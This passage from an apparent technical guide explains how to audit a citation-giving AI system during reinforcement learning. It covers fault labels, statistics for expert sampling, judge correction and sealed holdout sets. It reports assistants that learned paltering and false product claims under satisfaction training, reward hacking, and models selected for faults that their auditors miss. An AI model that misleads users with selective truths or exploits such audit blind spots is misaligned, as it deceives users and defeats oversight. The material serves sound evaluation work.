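|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Software compares the quoted words with the source | Under a second per citation | Under half an hour |
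| Passage | An expert reads the text around the quotation | Two minutes per citation | 60 hours |
| Independent search | An expert looks for contrary evidence without seeing the answer's sources | One hour per question | 300 hours |

An independent search depends only on the question, so developers can reuse it at every checkpoint that answers the same questions. Across five checkpoints, reading the passages takes 300 hours in total. The search also takes 300 hours, because it is done only once, plus the time needed to compare each new answer with what the expert found.

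The expert should not see the answer's sources before searching, because early evidence can steer a search. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, had two language models search fixed collections of studies for 200 questions from systematic reviews. Each study had a score between −1 and 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The average score of the studies a model read differed by about 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first. The experiment did not include human experts, who may be less easily steered.

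The labels should show where an answer fails:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quotation fault | The quoted words are missing from the source or differ from it |
| Context fault | The words are genuine, but the surrounding text changes their meaning |
| Omission | The quotation is fair, but the answer leaves out evidence that would change its conclusion |
| No fault found | The answer passed every check that the auditors made |

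Auditors also need to record the deepest level of checking they reached. Otherwise an answer that nobody checked for counter-evidence would look as good as one that held up after a search. These labels supplement the usual ones for full, partial or no support.

Existing scales often merge the two faults. The fact-checking organization PolitiFact uses "half true" for statements that leave out important details or take things out of context, according to the scale reproduced in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). Developers need to separate the two faults because they need different remedies. Longer quotations may fix a context fault, but only a better search or a fairer selection of evidence can fix an omission. Auditors who want finer labels could borrow from *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which sorts omissions in news articles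 into eight types, including missing comparisons and understated risks.

Suppose context faults fall from 20% to 10% of answers during training while omissions rise from 10% to 25%, and there are no quotation faults. Experts who read only the passages would report a ten-point improvement, but the share of answers without a fault would fall from 70% to 65%.

### Paltering before and after training

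*Machine Bullshit* defines paltering as the strategic use of partial truths to mislead or to obscure essential facts. The paper measured whether training on approval makes paltering more common and more harmful.

The experiment used 1,200 scenarios to test the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues had trained for immediate customer satisfaction. OpenAI's o3-mini checked each reply from before and after training for paltering, unverified claims, weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "may" or "many experts") and empty rhetoric.

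In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly named two models that had one and gave the price of the cheaper model, $302. After training, it recommended a third model, at $268, as the cheapest that "may" meet the requirement, although its information did not specify that model's filter. It praised the machine for being corded and bagless but left out that it was heavy and noisy. The paper presents this response as an example of paltering, but the response also called the machine popular with customers, which nothing in the assistant's information supported.

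After training, more than 80% of replies received the evaluator's highest satisfaction rating. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, increased by 57.8%, and unverified claims increased by 55.6%. Paltering rose by only 7.9% on a broader set of scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% on political questions.

The assistants also made plainly false claims more often. The share of Llama-3-8B's replies claiming that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information did not specify it. The model's own estimates of the facts, which the team obtained with multiple-choice questions, changed much less, so its claims mostly stopped reflecting those estimates.

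To estimate harm, the team fitted a linear regression before and after training:

utility = β₀ + β_P·P + β_U·U + β_W·W + β_E·E + error

Each capital letter is 1 if the reply contained that behavior (paltering, unverified claims, weasel words or empty rhetoric) and 0 if not. Utility is Liang and colleagues' measure, which runs from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. The utility loss associated with paltering nearly doubled, as its coefficient went from −0.49 to −0.89 (standard errors 0.06 and 0.08). The coefficient for unverified claims hardly changed, from −0.58 to −0.53.

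### Limits of the paltering result

The paper describes the decisions behind these utilities as human. In its two human studies, however, people judged labels and did not shop. In Liang and colleagues' training setup, the model that played the customer also made the purchase decisions, so the regression may measure harm to simulated customers.

The regression coefficients also compare replies with and without paltering, and training changed both groups. Before training, the replies without paltering probably included many honest statements that no product was suitable, which would lead a customer to buy nothing and have a utility of 0. Such statements were much rarer after training, so the remaining replies without paltering may have come mostly from scenarios with a suitable product. Suppose average utility after paltering stays at −0.2, while this shift raises average utility after other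 replies from 0.3 to 0.7. The difference would grow from −0.5 to −0.9 even though paltering did no more damage than before. The regression controls for the other three behaviors but not for whether a suitable product was available.

The labels are also uncertain. In one of the human studies, ten people judged each of 30 replies for paltering. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.11, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The o3-mini label matched the majority's verdict 70% of the time, and it always matched in the clear cases, where at least 80% of people agreed. When other participants saw the model's reasoning first, they agreed with its paltering labels 92% of the time, but *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them.

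Low agreement was almost inevitable because the participants saw only the conversation. A participant who did not know that the vacuum cleaner was heavy could not tell that the assistant had left this out.

The results are good evidence that training on immediate satisfaction can make selectively true statements more common when the customer cannot see the facts, but weaker evidence that each such statement became more harmful. They also come from small models in a shop setting without citations, whereas readers of a cited answer can open the source. Wen and colleagues' trained model, which quoted story fragments to support a wrong answer, is closer to a citation system.

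### Detection by people and models

People do much better when they have the missing information. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news previews, each a headline and a picture, that mislead by omitting something in the article. Three people checked 1,000 labels against the articles and agreed with more than 94% of them. But two language models had produced the labels, and Li and colleagues had removed most of the doubtful cases by keeping only previews on which both models agreed.

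The same previews, half of which were misleading, were a harder test for open models, even with the article available.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Harmless previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after special training | 88% | 16% |

GLM-4.1V caught the most without special training, but mainly because it flagged so much. Subtracting the second column from the first gives Youden's index, which is 0.39 for GLM-4.1V and 0.72 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Special training raised the small Qwen model from 0.37 to 0.72 by teaching it to compare what a reader would infer from the preview with what the article supports. All of these tests correspond to reading the passage, since the models were given the omitted facts and did not have to search for them.

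Medical abstracts are a harder case because the source itself may be misleading. "Spin" is reporting that overstates a treatment's benefit. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints an abstract from a cancer trial in which the new treatment did not significantly delay progression (p = 0.43). The abstract concludes that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, with results slightly in its favor. An edited version without spin says the treatment was not more effective. An answer could quote the original conclusion accurately and in context, and an expert who read only the abstract might approve it.

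Yun and colleagues tested 22 models, now several generations old, on 30 such abstracts and their edited versions. The models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%. But when the models rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10, spin raised every model's rating by more than the 0.71 points it added to human experts' ratings in an earlier study. This held even for models good at detecting spin, so a model judge may detect spin when asked about it but still be influenced by it when asked something else.

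Judges can also ignore counter-evidence they are given. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) used 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. For instance, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three model judges returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

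Across all 150 claims, the panel chose one side 18.7% of the time, and four newer judges working alone did so 21.3% to 48.0% of the time, although the instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it. In a new conversation, two of the judges identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. Auditors who use a model for the final comparison should therefore ask the model separately whether the evidence conflicts. Nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable verdicts.

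*RCMN* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that judged public messages using the claim and some context. The models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it was misleading when that depended on omitted information.

### What an answer owed its reader

No answer can mention everything, so experts need a rule for which omissions count. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers one from fact-checking, where missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In the drug example, the review changes the verdict from yes to no, so the answer should have mentioned it. If the user had asked only what the original trial found, the answer could have left the review out.

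The rule works poorly for questions of degree. A review that found a benefit of half a day would not change a "yes" answer, but it would matter to a hospital deciding whether to pay for the drug. Experts may also disagree about whether a review of older patients applies to a question about adults in general. To separate such disagreements from mistakes, each expert can write down what a good answer must contain before seeing the system's answer. If both experts found the review but only one required it, they disagree about the standard, whereas if one never found it, that expert's search was incomplete.

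A one-sided answer is not necessarily at fault either, because the evidence in some debates is one-sided. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that between 54.7% and 94.8% of deep-research responses to debate questions were one-sided, depending on the system, but these figures are not rates of harmful omission. A clearer sign of a problem is that GPT-5's deep research gave one-sided answers that followed the user's framing when the same debate was put from opposite sides. Asking held-out questions from both sides is an easy way to find answers that deserve an expert search for missing evidence.

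Once experts have found an omission, the system's search log can show whether the search missed the omitted source or the system retrieved it but didn't select it as evidence. Neither case proves that training taught the model to hide evidence. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which studies explanations of automated decisions, found that deliberate selection can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation after the fact. Comparing omission rates across checkpoints on the same questions is more informative than trying to infer intent from one answer.

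### Estimating what two searches both missed

Experts miss things too, and a second independent search can help to estimate how many. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose that one expert finds *a* relevant studies, another finds *b*, and *m* studies appear on both lists. If the searches are independent, the share of the second expert's studies that the first also found, *m*/*b*, estimates the first expert's chance of finding any relevant study. The estimated total and the number both missed are then

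total = a·b / m

missed by both = (a − m)(b − m) / m

If one expert finds 12 studies and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. With no studies in common the formula gives no estimate, and with only one or two the estimate is very unstable.

Many omissions involve a single decisive document, so counting answers across the whole sample often works better. Suppose that, among 200 answers, one expert finds omitted counter-evidence in 40 and the other in 36, with 24 answers flagged by both. Together they have found 52 faulty answers, and the estimated total is 60 (40 × 36 / 24). That gives an estimated omission rate of 30%, compared with 20% from the first expert alone. The experts must apply the same standard for what counts as an omission, because a disagreement about the standard would look like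 a missed document.

The estimate is much too low when some evidence is hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 30 relevant studies, 10 prominent and 20 obscure, and each of two experts has a 90% chance of finding any prominent study and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each finds 11 studies, and 8.3 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of 14.6 studies, which implies that the experts missed about one, but they actually missed 16. The overlap is large because both experts found the same prominent studies, so it isn't evidence that they found most of the relevant ones.

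Experts who search the same database with the same keywords can also miss the same studies. Replacing them with two AI agents may make this worse. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents favored evidence they encountered early or repeatedly, so two agents using the same search engine could easily miss the same studies.

Other mistakes inflate the estimate. If one expert searches medical journals and the other searches trial registries, their results will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything. The overlap also shrinks if they fail to notice that two papers report the same trial. The experts should search the same sources, choose their own search terms, and match their results by trial rather than by title.

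Neither expert can find results that nobody published, and no amount of overlap reveals them. Xiao and colleagues handle unreachable evidence with a range instead of a single estimate. Let ρ be the share of studies that a search cannot reach and θ the average evidence score of the rest. Since every score lies between −1 and 1, the average over all studies must lie between

(1 − ρ)·θ − ρ and (1 − ρ)·θ + ρ

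On a scale from −1 to 1, if the reachable studies average 0.4 in the drug's favor and 20% of all studies are unreachable, the overall average is between 0.12 and 0.52, so it favors the drug whatever the missing studies found. If 40% are unreachable, the range is −0.16 to 0.64, and the missing studies could reverse the conclusion.

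## Designing expert audits during reinforcement learning

Suppose a team is about to train a citation system with reinforcement learning and wants to know whether raters will approve more of its unsupported answers as training proceeds. The team plans to have experts label samples of answers so it can measure the false positive rate, *f*, before training and at ten checkpoints during the run.

### Decisions to make before training

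| Decision | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | *f*, counted over whole answers |
| Questions | The same 2,000 held-out questions at every checkpoint, plus a few hundred new ones each time |
| Checkpoints | One before reinforcement learning and ten during it, closer together early on |
| Blinding | Experts do not see the checkpoint, the raters' verdict or each other's labels |
| Alarm | A statistically significant rise in *f* over the starting checkpoint |
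| Action | Pause the run and have experts read 50 approved but unsupported answers before anyone changes the reward |

A team that decides these points after seeing the results can usually find a reassuring number. Even if *f* has risen, for example, overall support may have improved, or the gap between approval and support may have stayed level.

The early checkpoints matter because reward hacking can begin quickly, as it did by step 68 in one of the rubric experiments described earlier.

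Each batch should mix new answers with some from the starting checkpoint, because experts may look harder for faults if they know a batch comes from late in the run. Like reused planted answers, the old answers also show whether the standards of raters or experts have changed. Blinding is never complete, since later answers may be recognizably longer or formatted differently.

Developers need to decide in advance how they will respond to an audit alarm, because alarms usually come at an awkward time. A written rule makes it harder to set warnings aside, as OpenAI did when its testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update.

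### The same questions or new ones

Hard questions tend to stay hard, so asking the same questions at every checkpoint removes some of the noise from a comparison. If the scores at two checkpoints each have variance σ² and a correlation of *r* across questions, the estimated change over *n* questions has variance

2σ²(1 − r)/n

With separate sets of questions, the variance is 2σ²/*n*. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) estimated that, across six collections of human-scored machine translations, comparing two systems on different inputs rather than the same ones increased the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the collection. By the formula above, the largest increase corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, and a team without matched inputs would need 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision.

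The benefit is smaller for *f*, because only questions with unsupported answers at both checkpoints form pairs. A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn which questions the model fails and may adjust prompts or training data to suit those questions, even unintentionally.

Auditing new questions alongside the fixed set lets the team check whether the fixed set still represents the system's behavior. If *f* stays at 0.40 on the fixed questions but climbs to 0.50 on new ones, the fixed set is no longer representative. A few hundred new questions are too few to establish this at one checkpoint, but the team can pool results from several checkpoints.

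### How many answers experts must label

The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *f* from 0.40 to 0.50, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For independent samples of equal size, the number of unsupported answers per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives about 385. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 393 per group for a difference of almost the same size, using a slightly different approximation.

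Nobody knows which answers are unsupported until experts have read them. If half are unsupported, experts must label 770 answers per checkpoint. With five cited claims per answer and two minutes per claim, that takes about 128 hours per checkpoint, or about 1,400 hours for all eleven.

As training raises the share of supported answers, experts have to read more answers to find the same number of unsupported ones. Once 80% are supported, they have to read 1,925 answers to find 385 unsupported ones. A team that always labels 770 would then find only 154 and have a much weaker test, so it should choose a sample size that it expects to include enough unsupported answers late in the run.

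Detecting smaller effects requires larger samples. A rise from 0.40 to 0.45 requires about 1,530 unsupported answers per checkpoint. With 200, the smallest rise the team could detect with 80% power is from 0.40 to about 0.54. Even at the planned sample size, the audit at any single checkpoint will miss one in five true ten-point rises, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

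### Why five claims count for less than five answers

Experts often label claims, and it is tempting to treat 385 claims as 385 observations. But claims in the same answer share a question, a set of sources and a style, so the verdicts on them tend to agree. With *m* claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on claims in the same answer, survey statisticians multiply the required sample by the design effect:

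1 + (m − 1)ρ

With *m* = 5 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the required sample rises from 385 claims to 847. Only claims that enter the rate count towards *m*. If the team measures *f* among unsupported claims and a typical answer has two of them, the factor is 1.3.

Verdicts also cluster by rater, since some raters are more lenient than others. If 20 raters share 385 unsupported answers, each judges about 19. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one rater's verdicts would nearly double the sample needed to estimate *f* at one checkpoint. Much of this noise cancels out when the two checkpoints are compared if every rater judges answers from both, as long as nobody sees the same question twice.

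### Sampling by approval and weighting the results

Raters' verdicts cost less than experts' labels, so the team can have raters judge all 2,000 answers at a checkpoint and send only some to experts. The audit is about approved answers that turn out to be unsupported, so experts can learn more by reading a larger share of the approved answers than of the rejected ones.

However, unequal sampling distorts the raw figures. Suppose raters approve 1,200 of the 2,000 answers, and experts label half of the approved answers and a quarter of the rejected ones.

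| | Approved by raters | Rejected by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,200 | 800 |
| Labelled by experts | 600 | 200 |
| Found unsupported | 200 | 150 |
| Weight | 2 | 4 |
| Estimated unsupported answers | 400 | 600 |

The unweighted estimate of *f* is 200/350, or 0.57. Each approved answer in the sample represents two answers and each rejected one represents four, so the correct estimate is 400/1,000, or 0.40. If the team labelled approved and rejected answers at the same rate at the first checkpoint, but labelled approved ones at twice the rate of rejected ones at the second, omitting the weights would make *f* appear to rise by 17 percentage points even if it had stayed at 0.40.

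When weighted, these 800 labels give *f* a standard error of about 2.0 points. Without the raters' verdicts on the other answers, experts would have to label nearly 1,200 randomly chosen answers to get the same precision. Much of the reduction in labeling comes from calculating the approval rate from all 2,000 answers.

Every answer needs some chance of selection. If experts label no rejected answers, the team cannot count how many unsupported answers raters caught, so it cannot calculate *f*. Very small chances are also a problem, because an answer with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times when picked, and a handful of such answers can dominate the result.

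*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses the same kind of weighting to limit the number of errors in a dataset labelled partly by AI. Its method sends experts the items on which the model is least confident. This saves work when the model is more often wrong on those items, but the paper describes an extreme case in which the model is confident whenever it is wrong and uncertain whenever it is right, so experts spend their time checking labels that were already correct. A more persuasive answer might make a model judge wrongly confident in the same way. Choosing the sample by rater approval is safer here, because the audit is about approved answers.

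### Ten looks at the same run

If *f* never changes, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The team's tests aren't quite independent, because all ten compare a later checkpoint with the same starting sample. If that sample has an unusually low *f* by chance, every later checkpoint looks worse. With samples of equal size, sharing the starting sample lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 29%, but makes several false alarms in one run more likely.

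The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the ten tests. It keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. At the resulting 0.5% level, each checkpoint needs about 653 unsupported answers instead of 385 to keep 80% power. Running five audits instead of ten reduces the number needed per checkpoint to 573, but leaves longer stretches of training unchecked.

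Alpha spending divides the 5% unequally. Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced it in 1983 for clinical trials whose organizers want to examine the data before the end. The organizers choose a rule for how much of the permitted error to use by each stage, but they don't have to fix the number of looks in advance. A common rule uses only about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points by the halfway point and leaves the rest for the second half. This suits a trial that should stop early only for overwhelming evidence.

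The opposite is often better for a training run, because an early alarm saves the most computing time. The team could allow 1% for each of the first three audits and divide the remaining 2% among the other seven. The early audits would then need 573 unsupported answers and the later ones about 717. The team could also reserve some of the allowance for an unplanned audit in case the proxy and gold judges' scores start to diverge.

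The analogy with clinical trials is limited because patients in a trial keep adding information about one treatment, while each checkpoint is a different model with its own *f*. The usual formulas for combining interim looks at the data therefore don't apply directly, and dividing the 5% among the tests is the safe choice.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. An ordinary 95% interval makes that promise only for a sample size chosen beforehand. In a standard version based on the normal distribution, the half-width after *n* labels is

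(σ/n) · √[(n + η) · log((n + η)/(ηα²))]

where σ is the standard deviation of one observation, α is 0.05, and η is a constant that sets the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. Even there, the interval is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one. For an *f* of 0.40 and 385 unsupported answers, that means about ±7.6 points instead of ±4.9.

In return, experts can stop as soon as the result is clear. If *f* has jumped to 0.70, they may need only a small part of the planned sample. But each sequence covers only one checkpoint, so a team that wants protection across all ten still has to divide the 5% among them. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the related problem of deciding whether the system or its judge has changed, using methods that remain valid at any stopping time.

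For ten planned audits with fixed samples, the Bonferroni correction is enough. Alpha spending is worth the extra planning if some audits matter more than others. Confidence sequences are useful when expert labels are expensive and arrive slowly.

### Correcting many model labels with a few expert ones

Experts would now have to label about 1,300 answers per checkpoint. A model judge could label tens of thousands instead, but its errors would carry over into the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label. For the share of supported answers, the estimate is

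estimated support = J_pool − (J_sample − Y_sample)

J_pool is the share of a large pool of answers that the judge calls supported. J_sample is the share the judge calls supported in a smaller random sample that experts also label, and Y_sample is the share the experts call supported in that sample. The term in brackets measures how much the judge overstates support.

Suppose the judge labels 70% of 10,000 answers as supported. In a sample of 400, the judge labels 72% as supported and experts label 54%. The judge overstates support by 18 points in the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 answers is 70 − 18 = 52%. This is two points below the experts' 54% because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of answers the judge labeled as supported than the full set did.

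The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy. Its 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √[Var(J − Y)/n + Var(J)/N]

with *n* expert labels and *N* answers in the pool. If the judge agrees closely with the experts, J − Y varies little and the interval is narrow.

A refinement gives the judge's labels a weight λ:

estimated support = Y_sample + λ(J_pool − J_sample)

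With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 it uses the experts' labels alone. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best λ and a very large pool, the variance shrinks to

Var(Y)·(1 − ρ²)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. With a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, or about half. In a comparison of two independent samples with shares of 0.40 and 0.50, the number of expert labels falls from 385 to 197 per sample.

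A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach, because if half the answers are supported, the judge has to be right on 85% of supported and 85% of unsupported answers. A judge that is right 70% of the time has a correlation of only 0.4, which saves 16% of the labels. With λ = 1, using that judge would increase the variance by 20% compared with ignoring it.

To estimate *f*, the team uses the method to estimate the share of answers that are both unsupported and approved, then the share that are unsupported, and divides the first by the second. In the example where half the answers are supported and raters approve 80% of supported and 40% of unsupported ones, having raters review a very large pool halves the variance of the estimate, even without a judge. A judge that is right 85% of the time could remove up to 45% of the remaining variance. Together, these reductions would cut the expert labels needed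 from 1,300 to about 360. This best case assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. The judge helps less if persuasive answers mislead both.

A team that uses its expert labels to train the judge, or to choose its instructions, can't simply reuse them for the correction. The judge will do better on answers it was fitted to than on the rest of the pool, so the correction will be too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve this by splitting the labels into groups. With 400 labels and ten groups, the team trains ten judges, each on 360 labels, and checks each one on the 40 it has not seen, so all 400 labels contribute to both training and correction. It then averages the ten judges' labels over the pool.

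### Smaller savings in machine translation

The best test of these savings so far comes from machine translation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi used six datasets in which people and automatic metrics had scored the same translations from 11 to 17 systems. They treated each full dataset as the correct answer, repeatedly hid most of the human scores, and tested whether the combined method recovered the differences between systems.

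It usually did, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model, were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. A team that reports a judge's scores without correction could likewise get narrow intervals that usually miss the true value.

But the best metric for each dataset would save only 9% to 19% of the human labels, averaged over pairs of systems. These savings correspond to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.43, well short of 0.7.

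The type of comparison explains some of this. When both systems translate the same sentence, the metric has to predict which translation is better and by how much, and detecting that the sentence is difficult no longer helps. Averaged over all metrics, the correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for individual translations but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two translations. Using the same inputs for both systems was still more efficient in at least 92% of cases. An auditing team should therefore test how well its judge predicts changes between checkpoints before counting on a large saving.

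Very small expert samples can also make a standard significance test produce too many false alarms. In simulations with 20 human labels and no real difference between the systems, the false alarm rate reached as high as 12.3% instead of the intended 5%, because the test had to estimate several variances from so few labels. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the signs of the differences many times, stayed close to 5%.

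Citation checking may give better results than translation because a judge can compare a claim directly with its source. Nobody has measured the saving on checkpoints of a citation system.

### New expert labels at every checkpoint

The correction works only if the expert sample and the large pool come from the same distribution, an assumption Angelopoulos and colleagues state. Reusing an old correction during reinforcement learning breaks this assumption, because the model may since have learned to write answers that the judge overrates.

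Suppose that at the starting checkpoint the judge labels 70% of answers as supported and experts label 55% as supported, so the team subtracts 15 points from the judge's figure. Later the judge's figure is 80%. With the old correction, the team would report 65%, a ten-point improvement. If experts label new answers and find 52% supported, the judge now overstates support by 28 points, and support has fallen by three points.

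Even with the same questions and judge, the style or length of a new model's answers, or their resemblance to the judge's own writing, can change what a given score means. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this "transport failure". For each new model, the team should test whether the average difference between expert labels and corrected scores is zero. If it isn't, they should recalibrate or make no claim about the model's level of quality.

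That test also requires expert labels. If the judge and the experts disagree on about 15% of answers, detecting a ten-point change in their average difference takes well over 200 labels at each checkpoint. A team that has to collect that many labels may as well recalibrate every time.

Other methods have the same limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) allows the share of good answers to differ between the labelled set and the test set, but assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. It also notes that labelled sets are expensive, so developers collect them in advance and keep them fixed. Keeping them fixed is reasonable for comparing finished models with similar styles, but not for a model whose reward depends on pleasing a judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves systematic differences in style between the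 two sets to future work.

The judge should stay the same throughout the run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether 40 items scored by both an old and a new version of a judge were enough to translate old scores into new ones. The translation helped modestly for one judge and made matters worse for another. If a supplier withdraws the judge during a run, the team should save the old answers and rescore all of them with the replacement. The team also needs to watch for changes within a single version, like the drift in the citation checker described earlier.

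### When the experts are wrong

Experts make mistakes too, which is why some answers need labels from two of them. For the team, double labelling a random fifth of the sample would mean about 150 extra labels per checkpoint. For two experts, Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, is

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where *p_o* is the share of answers on which they agree and *p_e* the share on which they would agree by chance. If two experts agree on 85% of answers and each calls half of them supported, *p_e* is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. If each calls 90% supported, *p_e* is 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa can therefore fall during training merely because support has improved. The team should report plain agreement as well, separately for answers that raters approved and rejected.

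If each expert errs independently with probability *e*, two experts disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so disagreement on 9.5% of answers would imply an error rate of 5%. Such errors distort *f* only slightly. In the example where *f* is 0.40, they would raise the measured value to 0.42, because a few supported answers, which raters approve more often, would be labelled unsupported.

Expert errors do more damage when they become more frequent as answers become more persuasive. Suppose raters approve 40 of 100 unsupported answers at the first checkpoint and 60 of 100 at the second. Experts wrongly accept 5% of the approved answers at the first checkpoint and 25% at the second, where the answers are more convincing.

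| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers that raters approve | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, caught by experts | 38 | 45 |
| Unsupported answers that raters reject, all caught by experts | 60 | 40 |
| True *f* | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Measured *f* | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The true rise is 20 points, but the audit finds only 14. The experts also overstate support at the later checkpoint by counting 15 unsupported answers as supported. The audit misses more of the problem as the answers become more persuasive.

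Double labelling won't reveal experts' mistakes if the same answers mislead both experts, because they won't disagree. It helps to have experts read the source and write down what it establishes before they see the claim. A third expert can also take a sample of approved answers and look for the strongest reason to reject each one. To measure how many faults the experts miss, the team can plant faults copied from recent checkpoints, just as it does for raters. If experts miss a growing share of recent planted faults, the team should treat its estimate of *f* as too low.

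### Keeping a second sample sealed

An audit puts no selection pressure on the model if the team uses it only to monitor the run, but it does if the team uses the results to choose which checkpoint to release. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true *f* of 0.40, and experts label 385 unsupported answers from each. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 3.8 points too low on average. The team would release a checkpoint whose estimate was lowest by chance and report an *f* of about 0.36.

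An audit becomes less reliable if the team responds to every alarm by adjusting the reward and training again until the audit passes. If each attempt really raises *f* by ten points and the audit has 80% power to detect that rise, one attempt in five will still pass, and the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 67%. Selecting models this way can also favor those whose faults the experts tend to miss, so the audit becomes part of the training signal even though no audit score enters the reward.

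The strength of this effect depends on how hard the team optimizes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested a mild case, with six rounds of revision guided by a judge's comments. The answers improved, and the experiment ruled out gains specific to that judge of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. It did not test longer optimization or optimizers that remember earlier attempts. Choosing once among ten checkpoints is probably closer to this mild case than months of adjusting rewards, prompts and data against the same audit.

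The team can use a second sample to avoid selection bias in its final estimate. Before training, someone outside the team sets aside questions that neither the developers nor the ordinary auditors see. Once the team has committed to a checkpoint, that model answers the sealed questions, and raters and experts judge the answers under the usual limits and rules. Because these judgments played no part in choosing the checkpoint, the new estimate is not biased by any luck that helped the checkpoint get chosen. If *f* is 0.36 in the ordinary audit and 0.41 in the sealed sample, 0.41 is the figure to publish.

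The sealed sample should include at least 385 unsupported answers, as in the original plan, so that it can test the release on its own. Each sealed sample can be used only once, so if the result is bad and the team resumes training, its questions become ordinary audit questions and the next release needs a new sealed set.

If the team has selected a model whose faults its experts overlook, the same experts will overlook those faults in the sealed sample too, even though the questions are new. Different experts should label the sample, preferably people who had no part in the earlier audits and who search for the evidence themselves.
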